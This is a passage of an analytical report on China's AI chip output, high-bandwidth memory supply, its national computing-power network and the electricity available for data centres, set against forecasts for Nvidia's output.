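The 950PR figure is a target from a press report of Huawei's plans, not a count of chips. CXMT probably supplies the 950PR's memory, which resembles the low-power kind used in phones. The estimate for Chinese HBM combines SemiAnalysis's wafer figures with an assumption that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM. It also includes XMC, which Epoch AI expects to make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei.

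Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It attributes unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors to sales of smuggled HBM, then divides the excess revenue by a price of $15 a gigabyte to estimate the amount of memory. If the distributors charged several times that much, the same revenue would represent far fewer chips.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which supports the total but not the division between chips. The figure of 240,000 units for the 950DT with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic, because Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei sells HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

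An error there would barely change the 2026 total. If Huawei made only half as many of these chips, its output would fall by 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent. The stockpiled memory matters much more in 2026 because it supports almost 40 per cent of the computing power, but Huawei can't use it again in 2027.

### Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI's longer forecast leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the slower memory in the 950PR. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as many as Huawei.

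SemiAnalysis's wafer figures allow a rough estimate for 2027. If CXMT expands steadily and chips are finished five months after the wafers, nearly four times as much Chinese HBM would reach accelerators in 2027 as in 2026. Huawei would receive a slightly smaller share, so it could make about 430,000 H100-equivalents at present yields. Adding 750,000 chips with slower memory would bring the total to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output could therefore stay roughly flat in 2027 unless smuggled memory replaced the stockpile or CXMT's yields improved.

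Smuggling is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then rise to 11 million H100-equivalents, 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost about $300 billion, assuming 36 gigabytes a unit.

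The optimistic case for 2030 relies on Chinese factories instead. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make accelerators equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

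Other estimates put China's capacity at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month in 2030, which would reduce the range to about 8 million to 13 million H100-equivalents. The calculation also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 and that this chip, whose specifications Huawei has not published, has eight times the arithmetic performance of the 950.

Processor wafers could become scarce before Huawei reached that output. An Ascend 980 of that power would need about five and a half times as much silicon as a 950, even on a denser process. Making 3 million to 4.5 million of them a year would take roughly 55,000 to 85,000 advanced wafers a month, assuming that 70 per cent of chips the size of a phone processor work. That is more than China makes now, but within its target of 100,000.

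### Why the gap in bandwidth is smaller

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic performance. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the arithmetic performance of the Ascend 950DT, but it reads memory only twice as fast. Across the industry, arithmetic performance has improved faster than memory speed, so being several years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth.

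Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would have 1.4 per cent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Its total arithmetic capacity would be about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028. Bandwidth is the better guide to how many users the chips can serve, though arithmetic capacity is usually more relevant to a large training run.

Epoch AI also expects the arithmetic gap between Nvidia and Huawei to depend less on memory and more on processors by 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and pairs 2.7 times as much arithmetic with each gigabyte. By 2028, it would have 11 times as much memory and nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. Weaker processors would then account for nearly half of the gap, so more HBM would help Huawei less than it does now.

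Huawei is also trying to improve the memory itself. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a design with twice as many data pins in a given area as the chips those companies mass-produce. A better design could help Huawei catch up in speed, but its suppliers would still have to make it in quantity.

### Cambricon, T-Head and the rest

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and the next most important supplier may be Cambricon, a Beijing company that sells more than half of its output to ByteDance. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Up to 300,000 would be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. According to the same report, the yield of its largest dies was about 20 per cent, and finished processors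 might sit idle for lack of HBM. Popa (2026) notes in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, so the company may well miss its target.

Alibaba's T-Head is growing quickly. Alibaba began selling large systems built from its Zhenwu M890 chip in August 2026. The chip's successor, the V900, should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027 with three times the M890's computing performance, according to CFi.CN's account of Alibaba's November investor call. Baidu, Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX also design accelerators.

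Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of domestic AI computing output. If so, Chinese companies would produce a total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 220,000 coming from Huawei's rivals. This estimate may be slightly low. If Cambricon made 300,000 of its best chips, each half as powerful as an H100, they would provide 150,000 of the 220,000 and leave only 70,000 for all the other rivals, including T-Head. A total of 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100-equivalents seems reasonable, which is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

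Huawei's rivals add less to future growth in total accelerator output than their announcements suggest, because they need the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 to 65 per cent by 2028 as other designers expand. Beijing could give a state programme priority for this memory, but that would leave fewer accelerators for Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers.

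### Can these chips train a frontier model?

Huawei already makes enough chips for a large training run, but barely. A run like Grok 4's would need 290,000 Ascend 950s, equal to nine-tenths of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 950PR is excluded from this comparison because it is poorly suited to training. The 290,000 chips would cost at least 72 billion yuan at September's price. The frontier has also advanced since Grok 4.

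Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's current systems join 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix does the same with 384 chips, though each link is less than half as fast. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will link 8,192 chips. One SuperPoD is rated for about as much arithmetic as 4,100 H100s, close to the 4,300 that Qwen3-Max needed. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 35 SuperPoDs.

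Some links inside a SuperPoD are faster than others. Its chips sit in racks of 64, and the racks are arranged in eight groups of 16. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei publishes how much data each chip can send into the network, but not how much can cross the whole system at once, so outsiders can't yet tell how well a SuperPoD would train a large model. Its thousands of optical connections also add parts that can fail during a long training run.

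Programmers can reduce congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, but this is harder with Huawei's software than with Nvidia's. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, dates from 2018 and is still years behind. The estimate of 290,000 chips assumes they deliver 40 per cent of their rated speed. If poor software reduced that to 25 per cent, the same run would need 464,000 chips.

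DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips is the best-known warning. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues also blamed Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model. That attempt predates the Ascend 950, which adds hardware support for CUDA's programming model. Huawei has since opened much of CANN's code to outside developers and is adapting its chips to common AI software, so the failure is weaker evidence about what Ascend chips can do in 2027 than it was about 2025.

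Alibaba gave investors a much more positive account in November 2026, saying that it was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, 2026). Another manager on the call said that the company's own chips would fully support training very large models in the first quarter of 2027. This implies that they could not yet do so in November, at least for the largest runs.

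Alibaba's statements are good evidence that serious training on Chinese chips has begun. But the reports don't specify how many chips Alibaba is using or whether all of the training runs on them, which matters because Alibaba has reportedly also been training models in South-East Asia. The company also had reason to reassure investors after the new American restrictions. A finished Qwen model with a published chip count would resolve much of the uncertainty.

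There is less doubt that Chinese chips can run finished models. 饶 reports that Alibaba's M890 systems can serve models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Tencent told investors that it could run its efficient models on surprisingly few domestic chips. A state programme could benefit even if it trained its own model on foreign hardware, because companies that serve users with Chinese chips need fewer Nvidia chips.

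### Forecasts compared

| | Sceptical | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | Patel and colleagues: under 1 million chips without more foreign HBM | Huawei's reported expectation: 1.5 million chips |
| Chinese HBM | Downing: none in volume by November 2026 | Wang and colleagues: 100,000 CXMT wafers a month by the end of 2028 |
| Later output | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only: about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 | Epoch AI, rapid expansion: 12 million to 18 million in 2030 |
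| Training | DeepSeek's failed run | Alibaba: very large models on its own chips from early 2027 |

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 use slower memory that Patel and colleagues considered inadequate. Excluding those chips lowers the estimate to 750,000, which is consistent with the sceptical forecast.

The later forecasts depend mainly on how quickly CXMT learns to stack memory. If its yield rose from 25 per cent to SK Hynix's 70 per cent, the same wafers would provide 2.8 times as much HBM. Applying that full increase to Epoch AI's 2028 estimate gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is an upper limit because the estimate already includes some improvement. Huawei would still make less than 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but enough for 19 clusters the size Grok 4 needed.

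## The national computing-power network

China's data centres have many owners, including telecoms operators, internet companies and local governments. The national computing-power network is a state project to link these sites so that officials can monitor their capacity and customers can share and trade it. The network nominally has enough chips for several frontier training runs, but the chips are often hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart.

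### From "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to the six networks

Most demand for computing comes from the coast, where land and power are scarcer than they are inland. In 2022 Beijing launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to steer new data centres inland, as Balavadze (2026) explains in *China's AI Strategy*, a paper for the consultancy Rosa & Roubini. The inland province of Guizhou, long one of China's poorest, had more than 90 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2025 and hosts Apple's iCloud service for China through a local partner.

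Balavadze puts total investment in the programme's hubs at more than $28 billion (about 190 billion yuan). That now looks too low, since Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that leading private computing companies have invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia alone.

In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of "six networks" that will receive priority in infrastructure spending, alongside water, power grids, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. The NDRC is preparing a separate plan for each network, according to Liu (2026) in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*.

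### Eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones

Officials call the network's layout "8+10+3". The eight hubs are large regions, and the ten clusters are the districts within them where data centres concentrate. In the three computing-electricity zones, officials plan data centres and power supply together. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes what each hub offers:

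| Hub | Clusters | Main role or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Within 2 milliseconds of Beijing |
| Yangtze delta | Wuhu; delta demonstration zone | Sells computing to local industry |
| Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macau |
| Chengdu and Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Sends some training work to Xinjiang |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Wind and solar power, cold climate |
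| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, mild climate |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Trains models mainly on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Cool, dry air |

The state does not directly own most of these sites. China Mobile and the other state telecom operators run some, and companies set up by local governments own others. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu have built their own, and private data-centre firms rent out space. The network adds cables, common standards and a marketplace, but does not change who owns the machines.

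A manufacturer in Chongqing that wants to train a model could order computing time from a cloud provider or through the national service platform, which lists more than 2,000 products from over 200 providers. The provider finds a data centre with suitable free chips, perhaps in Xinjiang, and the manufacturer sends its data there. The data centre runs the whole job on its own chips and returns the finished model. Sending 100 terabytes would take about half an hour on a dedicated line of 400 gigabits per second, or 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second, and either delay is small if the job lasts for weeks.

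Work that needs a quick answer usually stays in the east, but the delay between regions is now small enough for many other uses, and a person using a chatbot would not notice it. In China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), NDRC spokesperson Li Chao puts the delay below 20 milliseconds between any two hubs, and between any province and the hubs.

Automatic scheduling is less advanced. Li said in June that the technology and rules for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) reports that the national platform was monitoring 1,450 of China's 2,450 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, or 59 per cent, at the end of July. Officials can use the platform to locate the chips, but they would need the owners' agreement or an order from Beijing to use them.

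### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them and link the country's scattered sites by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's sources said discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

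Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already used the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines for data infrastructure. The 2025 figure was a projection of total investment, whereas the programme Bloomberg describes would rely mostly on public money and exclude spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Officials may have kept the old number while changing what it covers.

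NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi has since publicly given a larger figure, saying on 31 July that the computing network would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). Liu's account attributes the estimate to unnamed outside institutions, so it is a forecast rather than a budget.

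That forecast requires little new state money. The combined capital spending of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu is about 640 billion yuan a year, or 3.2 trillion over five years at the same rate. The telecoms operators' computing budgets would add roughly 360 billion. The total is already almost 3.6 trillion yuan, although some of it pays for data centres abroad and other things.

The plan Bloomberg describes would need much more from the state. Even if it used the operators' entire computing budgets, more than 1.6 trillion yuan would have to come from elsewhere. New bonds could cover this, but the NDRC's published lists of bond-funded projects for 2026 gave no sign of spending on that scale.

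Bloomberg's sources also said that including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. The NDRC now expects more than 5 trillion for the grid alone, separate from the 4 trillion for computing. Most of the grid would also serve homes, factories and transport, so neither 5 trillion figure is a budget for AI.

The plan's adoption remains unconfirmed. The NDRC's July briefing, as Xinhua and Liu report it, included neither a 2 trillion yuan state budget nor an 80 per cent rule. The network roadmap that three agencies published on 26 November doesn't confirm the plan either. Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* (2026) describes a roadmap for telecoms as a whole, including 6G and satellites, and gives no spending figure. For computing, the roadmap provides for links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between hubs and areas of high demand,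 trials at 1.6 terabits, and a single national platform for monitoring and scheduling. It also supports clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators.

A chip shortage could delay the plan even if it is fully funded. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, Tom's Hardware doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips by 2028. The factories will probably produce the equivalent of 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100s in 2026, and Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies want the same chips.

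### What the 2,185 EFLOPS include

The industry ministry's total for June 2026 counts 16-bit operations (Zhou and Tang, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). It therefore equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry used the chips' ordinary ratings. Manufacturers often also advertise a doubled "sparse" rating, which applies only when a chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. If the ministry added up sparse ratings, the total would equal about 1.1 million H100s.

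An independent estimate suggests the higher figure is roughly right. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimates imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory. The official totals were 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and 1,882 at the end of March 2026, equivalent to 1.6 million and 1.9 million H100s. The match could be partly coincidence, because ChinaTalk estimates chip purchases, including smuggled chips, while the ministry has not explained which machines it counts.

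| Date | EFLOPS | Million H100s, at ordinary ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 |
| 2030 target | 9,800 | 9.9 |

The June 2025 figure is from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), and the December one is from Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The total grew by 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the year to June 2026. Chinese chipmakers probably produced less than that, so foreign chips must account for some of the growth, unless officials began counting older machines they had missed.

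The jump between June and July 2026 is suspicious, because an increase of 265 EFLOPS in one month would be almost a fifth of the growth in the whole previous year. The June figure comes from the industry ministry and the July one from the National Data Administration, which may count different things.

Older official targets are even harder to compare. A 2023 plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing by 2025, with AI computing making up 35 per cent, or about 105 EFLOPS. The reported AI total at the end of 2025 was fifteen times that. But Chinese totals in 2023 usually counted 32-bit operations, and an H100 performs about fifteen times as many operations a second at 16 bits than at 32, so the change of unit could explain the whole difference.

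Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) describes the industry ministry plan that set the 2030 target. To reach it, China would have to add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year from mid-2026, only slightly more than it added in the past year. Funding could be a tighter constraint. The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan works out to about 490,000 yuan for each H100-equivalent that China would have to add after 2025. Two of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs provide one H100-equivalent and cost more than 500,000 yuan at September's prices, before any spending on buildings. China would therefore need cheaper chips or more investment to reach the target.

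### Overbuilding and idle machines

After 2022, local governments rushed to build data centres. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, explains that officials had digital-development targets to meet and often paid little attention to demand or the local power supply. According to Balavadze, many assumed that state companies and public agencies would become customers. A new data centre also counts as investment as soon as construction starts, before anyone knows whether it will have tenants.

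Cities still compete for these projects. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund and offers computing vouchers. Jiujiang, a smaller city in Jiangxi, subsidises both computing and electricity. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city's guidance fund has paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mainly for power and computing infrastructure.

Estimates of idle capacity vary because they measure different things. The ministry's figure of 71.4 per cent for June 2026 is the share of rack space that contains equipment. Balavadze gives a typical utilisation rate of 20 to 30 per cent, without a clear source. These figures could both be true. If a data centre has filled 714 of its 1,000 racks and the machines in them are busy 30 per cent of the time, it does about a fifth of the work it could do with every rack filled and every machine busy. The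 28 per cent "cloud utilisation" that Schaefer cites for China measures how far organisations have moved to cloud services, not how busy machines are.

The 20 to 30 per cent rate does not apply to the whole 2,185 EFLOPS, so it does not show that 1.5 million H100-equivalents are idle. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varied widely between AI data centres, and it singled out those built by local governments and state companies. Demand has also grown since. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) reports that builders in Zhongwei are working through the winter because orders have risen sharply. Alibaba and Tencent are paying record prices for equipment, which they would be unlikely to do if good chips were idle nearby. The spare machines are more likely to be old, slow or difficult to use.

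Many data centres mix Nvidia and Chinese chips, bought in small batches as supplies allowed. A customer with software for Nvidia's chips can't simply move it to Huawei's, and a few hundred chips of each kind may be too few for a large job. Waiting doesn't help, because the chips lose value as newer models arrive.

Beijing has responded by tightening approvals for new projects. Balavadze reports that the NDRC now requires minimum utilisation rates and advance contracts with customers, and has barred local governments from smaller projects. In July it warned against a rush to build computing centres and called for supply to match demand, according to Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). The industry ministry is working on standards for pricing computing and assessing its quality, which would help buyers compare distant suppliers.

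Officials are also trying to find customers for existing sites. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) describes "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms. Such firms could make good use of a few hundred ordinary chips.

### Why scattered sites don't add up to one training run

In a large training run, groups of chips work on different batches of data. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, and then all the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. This happens many thousands of times.

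Suppose two distant sites train a model with 1 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes after every batch, which takes 40 seconds on a link of 400 gigabits per second. If the calculations for each batch take 10 seconds, the chips will be idle at least three-quarters of the time. A single H100 can send data to neighbouring chips about nine times as fast as that link.

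Forty such links would cut the transfer to one second, and a single optical fibre can carry dozens of channels on different wavelengths of light. The state could afford to connect a few important sites this way, especially if they were close together, but connecting hundreds of small ones would cost much more and gain little.

Distance also causes delay, which extra cable can't reduce. Chips inside a data centre often share the work on a single layer of the model and exchange partial results hundreds of times per batch. If each exchange were delayed by 20 milliseconds, 500 exchanges would add 10 seconds to each batch. Developers therefore keep this work within one site and combine results between sites only once per batch.

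The slowest site also sets the pace. If one site finishes its share in 8 seconds and another takes 12, the faster one waits for a third of the time. Engineers can give the slower site less work, but they have to rebalance when machines fail. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips makes this harder, because the chips need different software and may round numbers differently. In *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, the industry ministry lists a system for managing mixed chips at different sites as a research challenge. It also seeks a platform that can train stably on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days, a modest goal by frontier standards.

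A model can be trained across several sites with the right equipment. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple data centres, according to its technical report (2023). It had its own fast network and used the same kind of chip throughout, which is very different from linking the varied hardware that China's local governments have bought.

Sites can also communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining results. In their tests, it matched ordinary training with one five-hundredth of the communication. In the example above, a 40-second transfer every 500 steps would waste less than 1 per cent of the time. However, those tests used very small models. Each site also needs enough memory and computing power to train the whole model, which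 rules out most small data centres.

Scattered sites are more useful for the rest of a programme's work. In training that rewards a model's good answers, different sites can generate the answers and send them to a central cluster, which updates the model. The answers are text, so they take little bandwidth to send, but the cluster must regularly send updated weights back to the sites. Scattered sites can also run small experiments and serve users. A state programme could move this work to the national network and keep its best cluster for training that needs tightly linked chips.

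### Larger sites

*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Gu and Yang, 2026) reports that China had 52 sites with at least 10,000 accelerators in June 2026, up from 42 six months earlier. CAICT considers a cluster of that size necessary for training a large model from scratch, and smaller centres suitable for adapting and running models. A site with 10,000 Ascend 950s would have about 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run like Qwen3-Max's but only about 3 per cent of what Grok 4 needed.

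The largest known Chinese clusters are much bigger. In July, the NDRC announced that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips had entered service, according to JRJ's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026). If its chips perform like Huawei's current models, the cluster is equivalent to 50,000 to 80,000 H100s. It could then complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in six to ten months if the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Liu reports that another site, in Zhengzhou, is running 60,000 Chinese chips.

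A one-gigawatt site could hold about 700,000 H100s, nearly five times what Grok 4 needed, if each chip and its share of the cooling and networking used 1.4 kilowatts. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so a site filled with them would be equivalent to fewer H100s. China Daily reports that China Mobile is building "gigawatt-level" data parks and has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, but it doesn't name the sites or say how much is running. At Jensen Huang's prices, 7 gigawatts would cost at least 2.4 trillion yuan, more than 60 times China Mobile's computing budget for 2025. Much of the 7 gigawatts must therefore be long-term plans, or buildings that customers will fill with their own servers.

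Most new data centres in the hubs are far smaller than a gigawatt. One about to open in Qingyang has just over 12,000 standard racks. At the official 2.5 kilowatts per rack, it would draw about 30 megawatts, or 3 per cent of a gigawatt.

Horinger may be the best place to combine existing sites. It is part of Hohhot, which has about 120 EFLOPS of AI computing by Lian's figures, or roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents if that total is for 16-bit operations. CCTV reports that another 26 computing centres are under construction there. Linking neighbouring buildings with short, high-capacity cables would be much easier than linking sites in different provinces. The owners would still have to install compatible chips and agree to work on the same model.

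## Electricity supply for Chinese data centres

Combining neighbouring data centres, as could be done in Hohhot, also concentrates their demand for electricity. China is well placed to meet that demand, because it uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds far more generating capacity each year. Power is also cheap in the inland provinces, but Chinese accelerators need more of it for the same work.

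### Capacity and demand

Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most electricity that power stations can generate at one moment. Energy delivered over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, so 1 GW supplied continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh.

China had 4,160 GW of capacity at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects the year's additions to exceed 350 GW, as 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026) reports. The American figures in the table are rounded:

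| | China | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generating capacity | 4,160 GW | about 1,300 GW |
| Additions planned or forecast for 2026 | over 350 GW | about 60 GW, without batteries |
| Yearly electricity consumption | about 10,800 TWh | about 4,200 TWh |
| Data-centre consumption | about 200 TWh | 176 TWh in 2023 |
| Data-centre forecast | 774–800 TWh in 2030 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |

The American data-centre figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The lower Chinese forecast is from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports that the firm expects consumption to rise almost fourfold, which implies that data centres use about 200 TWh a year now. The higher forecast is from the National Energy Administration (NEA), China's energy regulator, which told reporters in October that computing would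 add more than 100 TWh of demand a year, according to Xinhua.

Monthly statistics cover a narrower category, "internet data services". The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) puts the category's consumption at 89.2 TWh in the first ten months, up 40.8 per cent. At that pace it would reach about 110 TWh in 2026, roughly half of Wood Mackenzie's total. The category probably leaves out many data centres that banks, government bodies and other organisations run for themselves.

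China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to include power for AI, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). The National Energy Administration expects national consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year over that period, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), so computing would account for about a sixth of the growth.

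So far, users other than data centres have needed less electricity than planners expected. In July the council forecast that consumption would grow by 5 to 6 per cent in 2026 (Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026)). By October it had cut that forecast to 4 to 4.5 per cent, partly because of a cooler summer and weaker heavy industry. The midpoint of the forecast fell by about 130 TWh, which is more than the NEA's minimum estimate for a year's growth in electricity use by computing.

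### Why wind and solar overstate firm supply

In July 2026 solar overtook coal as China's largest source of generating capacity. Coal still supplied 49.1 per cent of the electricity generated in the first nine months of the year, according to the NEA. Coal plants can run at night, when solar farms produce nothing.

A typical Chinese solar farm generates as much in a year as it would in about 1,100 hours at full power. Matching the yearly consumption of a 1 GW data centre would therefore take about 8 GW of panels. The equivalent figure for wind farms is around 2,000 hours, so it would take more than 4 GW of turbines. Either way, the data centre would need another supply for the hours with too little sun or wind.

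Wind and solar made up 67.8 per cent of the capacity that China added in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai. As their share rises, the average power station runs for fewer hours. 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives an average of 2,406 hours from January to October, which is a third of that period and 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. Capacity grew by 10.9 per cent in the year to October, but electricity consumption rose by only 3.7 per cent in the first ten months.

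Firm capacity, which can run when customers need it, is a better guide. The council's forecast implies that China will end 2026 with about 1,600 GW of fossil-fuel plants and 550 GW of hydropower, nuclear and similar plants. The total of 2,150 GW is about 40 per cent above July 2025's peak demand of roughly 1,500 GW. The real margin is smaller, because demand peaked higher this summer, some plants are always down for repairs and rivers run low in winter.

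China is building 36 nuclear reactors, which would add 38.9 GW of firm supply, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA 2026). If they ran 90 per cent of the time, they would produce about 300 TWh a year, half the growth in computing's electricity use that the NEA forecasts between now and 2030. Some of the reactors will not open until after 2030.

### From the power station to the data centre

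Much of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. Ultra-high-voltage lines, usually at 800,000 volts, carry the power east with small losses. China has 25 such lines that use direct current, and Xinhua gives their combined capacity as more than 340 GW. At a typical 8 GW each, they would carry about 200 GW, so Xinhua's figure probably includes other west-to-east lines.

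China builds these lines quickly. Work on one from Shaanxi to Anhui began in March 2024, and it entered service this year. SunZia, an American line that carries wind power from New Mexico and has less than half the capacity, spent about 17 years in planning and permitting before construction began. Chinese grid companies invested more than 600 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu together are likely to spend in the whole year.

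Building data centres near power stations reduces the need for long-distance transmission lines. Under a scheme called direct green supply, a wind or solar farm feeds a data centre through a dedicated line. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules for the scheme and local authorities had approved 12 computing projects. National rules from 2025 require the farm to cover at least 30 per cent of the customer's consumption, so a data centre in the scheme may still take most of its power from the grid.

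Chinese grid operators switch off some wind and solar power when the grid can't absorb it all. In 2024 they discarded between 3 and 4 per cent of potential output, or about 70 TWh, enough in total to run eight 1 GW data centres for a year. But the surplus comes in bursts, mainly on sunny middays and windy nights, and accelerators are too expensive to leave idle between them.

Batteries can move some of the midday surplus to the evening. In September, China had 167 GW of batteries and other new storage, 63 per cent more than a year before. This storage could hold 435 gigawatt-hours, enough to run at full power for 2.6 hours. A 1 GW data centre would need 12 gigawatt-hours, almost 3 per cent of the national total, to run through a windless 12-hour night, and far more to run through a calm week.

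Coal plants cover the longer gaps. Since January 2026, electricity customers have paid them at least 165 yuan a year for each kilowatt of capacity, whether or not they generate. Keeping 1 GW on standby therefore costs at least 165 million yuan a year, plus fuel when it runs. Existing plants have spare capacity, since coal generation fell by 4.6 per cent in August from a year earlier, or roughly 24 TWh. That is equivalent to more than 30 GW running all month. China could supply many new data centres by burning more coal, but that would make its climate targets harder to meet.

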